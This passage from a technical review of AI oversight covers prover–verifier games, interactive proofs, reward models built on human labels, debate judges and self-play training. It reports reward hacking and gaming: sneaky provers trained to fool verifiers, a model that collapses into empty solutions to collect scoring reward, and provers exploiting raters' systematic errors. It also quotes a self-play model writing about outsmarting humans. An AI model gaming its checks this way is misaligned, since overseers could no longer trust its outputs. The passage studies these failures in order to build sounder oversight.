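The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This follows from the design, because a translator that copies the answer can't lose accuracy. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check, but they report that the translations became shorter and better structured. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Both results are encouraging, though they come from only two rounds.

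The 22.3% figure also calls for caution because it comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, which used a weak starting model that could not reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that the lack of prior reasoning may be another main cause of the tax. If so, a single prover with a private scratchpad might do nearly as well as their two models.

When the work is split between a solver and a translator, the translated solution can show the overseer that the answer is right, but it may not reflect how the solver found it. That is enough if the overseer only wants to rely on the answer. To check whether the solver is reasoning in a dangerous way, the overseer would still have to read the original solution, which the solver was not trained to make legible.

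### Does training for correct answers always hurt legibility?

Training on final answers alone has since become a standard way to teach language models to reason, so the first half of the 2024 result matters more now. Later work supports it only in part. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. They then removed that answer from the model's reasoning and had a stronger model work it out from what remained, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

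Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. It rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both insufficient and irrelevant to the model's answer, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the reasoning had contributed little to performance.

Yu and colleagues report that an extra reward for reasoning that is sufficient and actually used fixes the problem without reducing accuracy. If that result holds up, this kind of legibility may not require any trade-off. But it is weaker than the kind Kirchner and colleagues wanted, because a text can count as sufficient even if it skips steps, and the measure does not test whether a reader would reject a convincing wrong solution.

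Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared finished models instead of following one through training. They took problems that 12 open models had solved, gave two small models the first part of each solution and checked whether they could finish it. Across about 84,000 solutions, more accurate models tended to be less helpful to the small ones, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy and came 11th of 12 for helpfulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. The study excluded the leading closed models because their developers release only summaries of their reasoning.

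A learned verifier can raise accuracy if the builder uses it to find errors rather than to enforce a readable style. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a reasoning model together with a second model that marks its work in short slices. The reasoning model is still rewarded for a correct final answer, and the marks add information about where a solution went wrong. On a 2024 competition mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.3 points higher than strong reinforcement learning baselines, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.0 points higher.

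### Verifiers that ask questions

In all these games the prover hands over a finished text and the verifier scores it. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions first. They call the result a neural interactive proof and compare it with four other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Provers | Exchange | What it can settle in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, as in Anil and colleagues | One | One message to the verifier | NP |
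| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two, in competition | Two rounds | MA |
| Debate | Two, in competition | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many rounds of questions and answers | PSPACE |
| Multi-prover version | Two, unable to talk to each other | Many rounds of questions and answers | NEXP |

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the prover and verifier in a neural interactive proof form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to a stable outcome in which the verifier commits first. The result requires training for the worst case rather than the average. They suggest adding a player that searches for the worst questions, but their experiments mostly rely on simpler methods.

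Their first task is to decide whether two small networks of points and lines are the same apart from the labels on the points. They limited the verifier so that it couldn't solve the task alone. When it can ask questions, it can test the prover by picking a random point in one network and asking for the matching point in the other. A prover can answer reliably only if the networks match. Verifiers trained to question one prover became nearly perfect at recognising matching pairs, while the other arrangements brought no improvement. The verifier can't ask anything under the single-message rule, and the test is harder to learn with two provers. The task therefore favours one prover and many questions, so the ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

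In the second task, which is closer to practical oversight, the verifier decides whether a Python program does what an English description asks for. Hammond and Adam-Day took correct solutions to programming challenges and had GPT-4o-mini insert a bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. They kept only bugs that made the program fail a test, so the labels come from running the code. They trained GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for eight rounds.

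Every arrangement beat a verifier trained alone. The one-prover and multi-prover versions with questions did best, gaining about 11%. As a rough measure of worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test program ten times and counted those the verifier got wrong every time. The multi-prover version had the fewest such programs.

### How training goes wrong

That 11% gain partly reflects a failure in the baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day used expert iteration, which trains the next version only on conversations in which the verifier reached the right verdict. Suppose a verifier starts out too strict, accepting 20% of correct programs and rejecting 90% of buggy ones. From 100 programs of each kind, the method keeps 20 acceptances and 90 rejections. More than four fifths of the new training examples are rejections, so the next verifier is even stricter. This happened both to the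 verifier trained alone and to debate.

To address this, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some conversations, and reduced that share as training went on. The verifier trained alone became much more accurate. The interactive arrangements changed little on average, with some improving and others getting worse, so their lead over the baseline shrank. Worst-case performance improved in every arrangement, particularly in debate.

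An adversary can also counter excessive strictness. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes an idealised game in which two searchers supply evidence to a model that either answers or abstains. The sneaky searcher looks for evidence that is sufficient for an answer but so difficult that the model wrongly abstains. It attacks completeness rather than soundness, the target of Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover.

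Another failure is collusion, in which both players earn rewards without doing the task. *$V_1$* (2026) trains a single model to write solutions and to score them in pairs, rewarding scores close to the truth. If both solutions in a pair can be wrong, the model may start to write empty solutions, which are easy to recognise as wrong. It then earns the full reward for scoring while it loses its ability to solve problems. The run would look like a success if judged only by the verifier's accuracy, so a builder should also track how many problems the prover solves, and could require every pair to contain a correct solution.

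A verifier may also fail to keep up with the sneaky prover. In Kirchner and colleagues' runs, the sneaky prover usually wins each round eventually, so the warning sign is how long it takes to win. If that time stops growing from one round to the next, the verifier has stopped improving. They also found that the helpful prover became less accurate late in each round, probably because it shares its weights with the sneaky one. Ending the round as soon as the sneaky prover succeeds limits this loss of accuracy.

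Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for each prover update in their one-bit task. Under the theory that Hammond and Adam-Day use, the prover should instead learn faster, so that the verifier always faces something close to the prover's best reply. The two methods are meant to reach different kinds of stable outcome. No experiment here compares them on language models, so a builder would have to try both.

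Even a well-trained verifier may fail in use, because people and programs tend to respond to a rejection by generating another solution and submitting that. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect solutions. If a model that can't solve the problem makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) therefore sets a stricter goal than a low average error. For most problems, the verifier should accept some correct solutions and no faulty ones. On those problems, no number of retries would get a faulty solution accepted. The verifier needs fewer labelled examples if it only has to accept one reference solution per problem, rather than a large share of all the correct ones, but it may then reject correct solutions that take an unusual route.

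## Human judgment hidden inside learned verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on problems with known numerical answers, so nobody had to read the solutions. Many tasks have no answer key, so developers pay people to label examples, and the verifier learns to predict how those people would label new ones. It can then run without a person, but its verdicts still partly reflect the labelers' judgment.

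### How people's judgments get in

The simplest way for human judgment to enter a learned verifier is through labels on whole answers. Someone marks each answer right or wrong, and a neural network called an outcome reward model learns to predict the mark. A process reward model scores each step instead, so it can show where a solution goes wrong, but training it requires labels for the steps.

Preference data provides less information about correctness. People see two answers and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a model to score that one higher. The loss is usually the one Kirchner and colleagues used, with "preferred" in place of "correct". People may prefer an answer because it is true or because it is polite and agrees with them, and the label doesn't record which. These preferences can also influence later models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward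 modelling, a proposal in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, to help train increasingly powerful systems.

Even when a language model does all the labelling, it applies the standards of whoever wrote the rubric. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), the labeller sorts reasoning steps into good, OK and bad, and marks a step bad if checking it would take detailed calculations or obscure references. A verifier that learns this rule will penalise some true steps because they are hard to check.

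A verifier that starts as a language model has already learned to predict human writing, including human mistakes. Human judgment can therefore influence the verifier even if a program supplies every label.

### Three ways to label reasoning steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and people labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. Before starting the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

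Under the instructions, a neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and limited to easily verified computations. A positive step also had to make progress, and all other steps were negative. As in *VersaPRM*, a correct step could therefore be labeled negative because a reader would struggle to check it.

The labellers also knew the correct final answer. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current verifier rated highly, because the verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. A labeller who knows that the answer is wrong knows that the solution contains a mistake and only has to locate it, but labellers lose this advantage when nobody knows the correct answer.

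On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidate solutions to each, the resulting process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model. Lightman and colleagues then used the process reward model to label solutions for smaller verifiers. Although no person labelled those solutions by hand, each label was a prediction of what a person would have said.

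Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, get step labels from final answers instead:

1. A model writes a solution, and the program cuts it off after the step to be labelled.
2. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from that point.
3. A program compares each final answer with the answer key.
4. The step counts as good if at least one completion reaches the right answer. A softer version uses the fraction that do.

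They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. People had supplied the problems and answers in two existing benchmarks, and the researchers labelled 160 steps by hand to check the method. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, 86% of the automatic labels matched the hand labels. Because the sample was only 160 steps, the true figure could easily be from 81% to 91%. The accuracy of the training set may also differ, because they labelled it with a different, 7-billion-parameter completer and eight completions per step.

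More completions made these yes-or-no labels less accurate. Suppose a step is wrong, but each completion has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer anyway, by recovering from the mistake or by luck. With four completions, the step has a 34% chance of being labelled good, and with eight, 57%. This error arises because the method rewards steps from which a particular model can still reach the answer, and it doesn't depend on what people find convincing.

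On the harder benchmark, a verifier trained on these computed labels beat one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. But there were four times as many computed labels, and they came from solutions more like those in the test, so the result doesn't show that computed labels are better than human ones.

Neither method is enough for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore combine human and automatic labels. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. The verifier writes a critique and predicts the score. If the expert's score is s and the prediction is s′, its reward is

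1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier can still earn this reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while citing a mistake that isn't there. The experts therefore also scored critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score reduces the reward for invented mistakes. The average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned those scores, so the gain partly reflects how well the verifier learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

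The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its proof counts for 76% of the reward and its self-assessment for 24%. A model that submits a worthless proof can still earn 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, but it earns nothing if it gives the proof full marks. Li and colleagues call this kind of training debate-like, since one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

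As the proofs got harder, expert scoring became slower, and in the last two rounds of training a program assigned all the labels. For each proof, it collected many critiques and ran the meta-verifier to check the problems they reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems in any critique, the proof got 1. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

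Repeated critiques help with flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally. If each critique has a 10% chance of spotting a flaw, 64 independent critiques will all miss it about once in 850 proofs. But if the experts never taught the verifier to recognise a kind of flaw, all 64 may miss it. The proof then gets a perfect score and becomes a training example that teaches the next verifier to accept the same flaw.

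Mathematical experts checked the model's highest-scoring proofs on recent contests. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The labels were evidently good enough to train a strong prover, at least for contest problems.

| Label source | What people supplied | How much | What software supplied |
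|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | A judgment of each step | About 800,000 labels | The solutions, and the choice of which to label |
| *Math-Shepherd* | Problems, final answers and a spot check | Two benchmarks and 160 labelled steps | Step labels for about 440,000 solutions |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Problems, rubrics, and scores for proofs and critiques | 17,503 problems; number of scores not reported | The proofs, the critiques and, in the last two rounds, all the labels |

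Other projects take the step labels from formal rules. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds chains of symbolic reasoning and labels each step by whether it follows from the earlier ones. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates ordinary mathematical steps into Lean and uses Lean's response as the label. The translation adds errors. In one example, a student-style solution correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean version names the relevant library theorem in a form Lean doesn't accept, so the step is labeled incorrect.

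### What the verifier learns from its raters

With enough ratings, a verifier learns to predict

P(a rater approves | the solution),

when the developer wants P(the solution is correct | the solution). The difference does little harm if raters make random mistakes. If they mislabel 10% of all solutions at random, the ideal verifier gives correct solutions 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so correct solutions still score higher.

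Systematic mistakes are worse. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct solutions, 95% of wrong solutions that are tidy and contain one small arithmetic slip, and 20% of other wrong solutions. A verifier that predicts these approval rates perfectly scores the tidy wrong solution 0.95 and a correct one 0.90. A prover trained against this verifier gets a higher reward for writing the wrong solution, even though no person takes part in the training. Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't help, because the verifier already predicts their ratings accurately.

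People make confident mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered questions and then discussed them with language models. They were at least 90% confident in 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. When people had little confidence, the models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. The participants weren't labelling training data, and labellers with an answer key would probably do better, but developers most need a verifier for questions that have no answer key.

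### Biases of language-model judges

Many builders prompt a language model to judge instead of training one. These judges often respond to features unrelated to correctness. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found strong biases based on the order and length of arguments, so they had each judge read every debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders, and set strict word limits.

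In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found that judges often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debates than when they answered questions directly. Showing both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy, so the researchers suggest that randomising the order is enough. Randomising keeps the bias from favouring one side overall, but the bias may still lead the judge to get individual debates wrong. In the same study, judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspect that models prefer text from their own family, but didn't test this.

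Human raters can also favour long answers or the first one they read, so these biases might come from human data, though neither study traced their origin. Other errors, such as approving a single colon as an answer, clearly aren't copied from humans. A learned verifier can therefore have both the raters' biases and errors of its own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that process reward models bring back the opacity and openness to gaming that fixed reward programs had removed.

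### Weak models as judges of debates

An opposing debater might compensate for such flaws in a weak judge by pointing out what the judge would miss. Recent results are mixed. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but mostly didn't help weaker models, while Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy once the judge was capable enough. Two studies from 2024 show that the benefit of debate depends heavily on why the judge is weaker.

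Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultants, and four models of equal or lower ability served as judges. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, everyone had the same information.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had an article to quote from, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate. On text-only questions where everyone had the same information, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering alone, made no significant difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B do worse.

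In another setup, the stronger model chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a developer would use it. When it chose the wrong answer and argued unopposed, judges usually went along with it. When another model argued against it, judges caught the error much more often but also rejected more correct choices.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning, including training on human feedback, prepared their judges to answer questions rather than judge debates. Training judges on debates might help. They didn't train the debaters either, and earlier training that encouraged honesty may have made those models less effective at lying.

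Khan and colleagues studied only the case in which the judge lacks information. Debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued over the answer to a hard comprehension question, quoting passages from the story. A program checked the quotes against the text. The judges saw the arguments and quotes but not the story.

| Judge | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
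| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language-model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. Human judges outperformed the model judges under every arrangement.

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and having a model choose the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive models raised the judge's accuracy when two of them debated, but lowered it when one argued alone as a consultant. The drop matters for a verifier with human blind spots, because a prover trained alone against it resembles the consultant. However, these results come from selecting arguments, and a debater trained for longer might find errors that its opponent can't explain to the judge.

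### When human labels do no harm

Some human labels contain almost no human judgment. If a person records that 7 × 8 is 56, or copies a contest's official answer, a calculator or another careful person would produce the same label. A verifier trained on these labels learns about arithmetic, regardless of who typed them. Most of the final answers used in *Math-Shepherd* are of this kind. On this view, a label depends on human judgment when competent labellers could reasonably disagree about it.

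*PRO-Step* (2026) offers some support. It trains a process reward model for systems that search for documents, reason about them and then answer. A language model labelled the steps, and a stronger one checked a sample. Their agreement, measured by κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added useful new information. That last figure is the least certain because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample.

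The argument is weaker for mathematical steps than it first appears. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work on human step labels never formally defined a correct step. It proposes that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it, which is close to the *Math-Shepherd* rule. Under that definition, a true step that is hard to check counts as correct, but labelers following the PRM800K instructions would mark it negative.

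Even the location of the first mistake depends on a convention. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a test set for finding errors in solutions, counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. The *LeanPRM* verifier reported 158 errors at an earlier step than ProcessBench did, and that number rose to 379 over successive versions. Its developers think the different conventions explain most of this, but haven't checked the cases. Even when a label can be checked entirely against a rule, choosing the rule is a human judgment.

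### Auditing a verifier for human errors

An audit can start with the paperwork and finish with a test:

1. List every source of labels, including the models that produced any automatic ones, and trace each back to people. For each source, record what the labellers saw, what instructions they had and how many labels they gave. Include the pretraining and later fine-tuning of the base model.
2. Separate labels that record checkable facts from those that require judgment.
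3. Find cases with a known correct verdict, such as programs with thorough tests or theorems with formal proofs. Ask people like the original labellers to judge them, without the answers if the original labellers had none.
4. Score the verifier separately on the cases that people got right and the cases they got wrong.
5. Run the same test on a verifier trained on computed labels. Cases that fool people may simply be hard, and this comparison helps to separate difficulty from inherited error.

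Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose people misjudge 100 of 1,000 solutions. A verifier trained on human ratings judges 95% of the other 900 correctly but only 30% of these 100, for an overall accuracy of 88.5%. A verifier trained on computed labels judges 90% of the 900 and 80% of the 100 correctly, for 89% overall. Despite the similar averages, a prover trained against the first verifier can get far more reward from solutions that fool people.

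FindTheFlaws, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, is one usable source of cases. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban. They contain correct and flawed solutions, and experts have recorded what is wrong with most of the flawed ones. The medical dataset shows how unreliable a single rater can be. Recchia and colleagues treated the consensus of several clinicians as correct. By that standard, one clinician working alone correctly described the error in 34% of flawed solutions, while the best model did so in 80%.

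Another part of the collection tests whether a verifier has the right reason for its verdict. Each argument in it gives the correct verdict on whether a computer program is right or wrong but misidentifies the program's errors. A verifier that has learned only to predict final verdicts has not learned to reject such arguments. The best model found the flaw in 40% of them, and human experts found it in 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another, so some of the reference explanations may be debatable.

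The collection is limited as an audit tool because many of its flaws are artificial, and because a language model decided whether each reported error matched the expert's description, which could favour certain styles of explanation. In medicine, the reference verdicts also come from people. If all the clinicians share a mistaken belief, a verifier that has learned it will pass the audit, and only evidence from outside their judgment, such as patient outcomes, could reveal the mistake.

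## Self-play against rule-based verifiers

A program can determine who won a game of Go without a human judge, so a system trained on the result doesn't learn from raters' mistakes. By playing against itself, such a system can produce as many correctly labelled games as its developers can run. Running a Python program and checking a Lean proof also give results that no person has to judge, and developers have built training loops around both.

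### How AlphaGo Zero improves

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a Go world champion, began by imitating expert games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not use them. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that human knowledge may be unreliable, too expensive or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, add that it may limit how well a system trained on it can perform.

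AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability p for each possible move and a prediction v of the result, where 1 means a win for the player to move and −1 a loss. Training repeats this loop:

1. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play. At each point, it follows the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus. Q is the average of the network's predictions for the positions that the search has already reached through that move. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
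3. The program picks its move at random, favouring the moves that the search visited most.
4. When the game ends, the rules name the winner. This gives a result z of 1 or −1 for each position, depending on whether the player to move went on to win.
5. Training moves p towards the search's probabilities, π, and v towards z. The improved network then plays the next games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. After five visits to A, its bonus is proportional to 0.6/6 = 0.1, while B, still untried, has 0.3. The search tries B next unless A has done much better so far. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through B, training raises the network's probability for B from 30% towards 75%, and the next search starts from a better guess.

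The training loss is

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term keeps the weights θ small. The program produces π, v and p itself. Only z comes from the rules.

The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting player beat AlphaGo Master, a program that used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11.

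Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It remained better than AlphaGo Zero at that task, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it at Go within 24 hours of starting training. A judge that scored moves by their agreement with experts would have given the weaker player the higher score.

### Search as a form of amplification

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes the program as a proof of concept for amplification. The network corresponds to the model being trained, and the tree search, which consults the network many times, takes the place of the person. With tree search, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the final network alone. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

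The comparison has limits. A commenter on the post points out that every game, even one of random moves, eventually has a winner, which keeps the network's training tied to real outcomes. A model that learns to predict a person who consults that same model has no equivalent check during its own simulations. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general.

He also cautioned that, although winning is the whole aim in Go, a tree search that pursued a simple goal in the real world would not preserve what people want. He hoped that a different kind of amplification, in which a well-intentioned model just thinks for longer, might preserve it.

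### AlphaProof and provers that pose their own problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof turns mathematics into a one-player game scored by Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a short command that changes the position. Each tactic subtracts one point, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into two parts that need 3 and 8 more tactics, its score from there is −8, for the longer part, instead of −11, for both. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and predicts the score, and a tree search tries the suggestions in Lean.

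A prover needs many different theorems, unlike a Go program, which starts every game from the same board. People have written relatively few theorems in Lean, so to train AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practise on.

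For each attempt, a scheduler picks a statement, sets a computing budget and decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. Lean verifies any proof or disproof that AlphaProof finds, and the network learns from both. One system therefore does both of the searches that two debaters would do in a debate judged by a proof checker. The main training run used computing equivalent to about 4,000 of Google's specialised chips running for 20 days. The share of statements neither proved nor disproved fell throughout the run.

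When AlphaProof fails to prove a theorem, it can also train on variants of it. A generator writes many of these, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them before trying the original again. On two sets of competition problems, this method solved 15 percentage points more of the problems than search using 12 chip-hours per problem, but it used far more computation, up to hundreds of chip-days per problem.

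AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest in the competition, after several days of computation. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal (Google DeepMind, 2024). AI systems now write Lean proofs of research results, so this score is no longer remarkable, but AlphaProof's training shows what a proof checker can do as the only source of reward.

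Other provers choose all their own problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions Minimo, a 2024 system that trains one agent to make conjectures and another to prove them. The kernel can confirm that a conjecture has a proof but not that the conjecture was worth proving, so the conjecturing agent needs a separate reward for choosing useful problems. Absolute Zero has the same difficulty with computer programs.

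### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Language models usually learn from rule-based verifiers without a tree search or a formal proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) follows the same pattern as Amit and colleagues' verifier feedback, but the verifier usually just compares the model's answer with a stored one or runs tests on it. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

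Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, for an average reward of 0.25. Some versions of RLVR compare each attempt with this average. The two right attempts score 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the six wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Difficulty therefore matters as much as correctness in choosing questions.

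DeepSeek-R1-Zero popularised the "zero" version of this method. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning written by people or other models. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, the pretrained model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

RLVR also needs questions, and usually answers. Zhao and colleagues list comparable models that were trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 human-selected problems. Tasks for AI agents can take more work to prepare because each one needs a working software environment and a reliable test of success. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites an earlier project that reported five months of human effort to generate such data.

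### One model that sets tasks and solves them

Absolute Zero also trains without supplied questions. A single language model takes turns as proposer and solver, and a Python interpreter checks its work in both roles. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver must supply whichever is missing.

| Task | What the solver sees | What it supplies | What Python checks |
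|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The output | Whether the answer equals the real output |
| Abduction | A program and an output | An input | Whether the program turns that input into the output |
| Induction | Half of the input–output examples and a short message | A program | Whether the program gives the right outputs, including on the hidden examples |

For the first two types, the proposer writes the program and the input, and running the program produces the output, so the proposer can't create a task with a false answer key. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain banned modules or give different outputs in two runs. The last test can miss an unreliable program. If a program gives one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs will agree 82% of the time.

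Training starts from one program that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model writes the first batch of tasks, and from then on the proposer sees six earlier tasks and has to write a different one.

To reward the proposer, the system lets the solver attempt each task eight times and calculates its success rate, s:

- If s is 0 or 1, the proposer gets 0.
- Otherwise, the proposer gets 1 − s.

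A task that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts has s = 0.25, so the proposer earns 0.75.

| Successes in 8 attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, although the highest payment is for a task that the solver manages only once. Their description fits better once luck is taken into account. If the solver has a probability q of success and its attempts are independent, the proposer's average reward is

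(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸.

The second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer gets no reward. The average reward peaks at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds 26% of the time. A task that the solver completes once in 100 attempts earns the proposer only 0.07 on average, so the proposer gains little by writing nearly impossible tasks.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer and solver share weights, so each update changes both.

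### Results and a warning

Zhao and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The models all came from the Qwen2.5 family, though not all were the same version.

| Model | Problems selected by people | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 coding model before training | 0 | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| The same model after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
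| CodeR1, trained on coding problems | 12,000 | 61.3% | 33.5% | 47.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained mostly on mathematics | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| PRIME-Zero, trained mostly on mathematics | 484,000 | 37.2% | 45.8% | 41.5% |

Absolute Zero had the best average by 1.8 percentage points. It led in coding by 0.3 points, but the models trained on mathematics problems were still better at mathematics. Its transfer between subjects is more surprising, because it practised only on code and gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Models trained on coding problems selected by people gained 0.65 points on average.

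Some of these scores are noisy. Two of the mathematics tests have only 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

Larger models gained more from training, which added 5.7 points to the average score of a 3-billion-parameter coding model and 13.2 points to that of a 14-billion-parameter one. But Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary RLVR on selected problems.

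The proposer's reward, despite its elaborate design, accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement from self-play. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general Qwen model only as a solver, leaving it to propose tasks without any reward for them, its average score rose from 39.8% to 45.4%. Training both roles raised the average to 46.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment", when the Llama model wrote during a task that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several such worrying passages and conclude that the method still needs oversight, which they did not study.

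The passage is weak evidence that the model had such a goal. One of the proposer's prompts asks for an "I.Q. test" that will challenge a "test subject", which may have encouraged talk of outsmarting others. But the incident does reveal a gap in the judging. Python scores only the answer, so the reward would not discourage such reasoning even if it were sincere.

### Later proposer–solver systems

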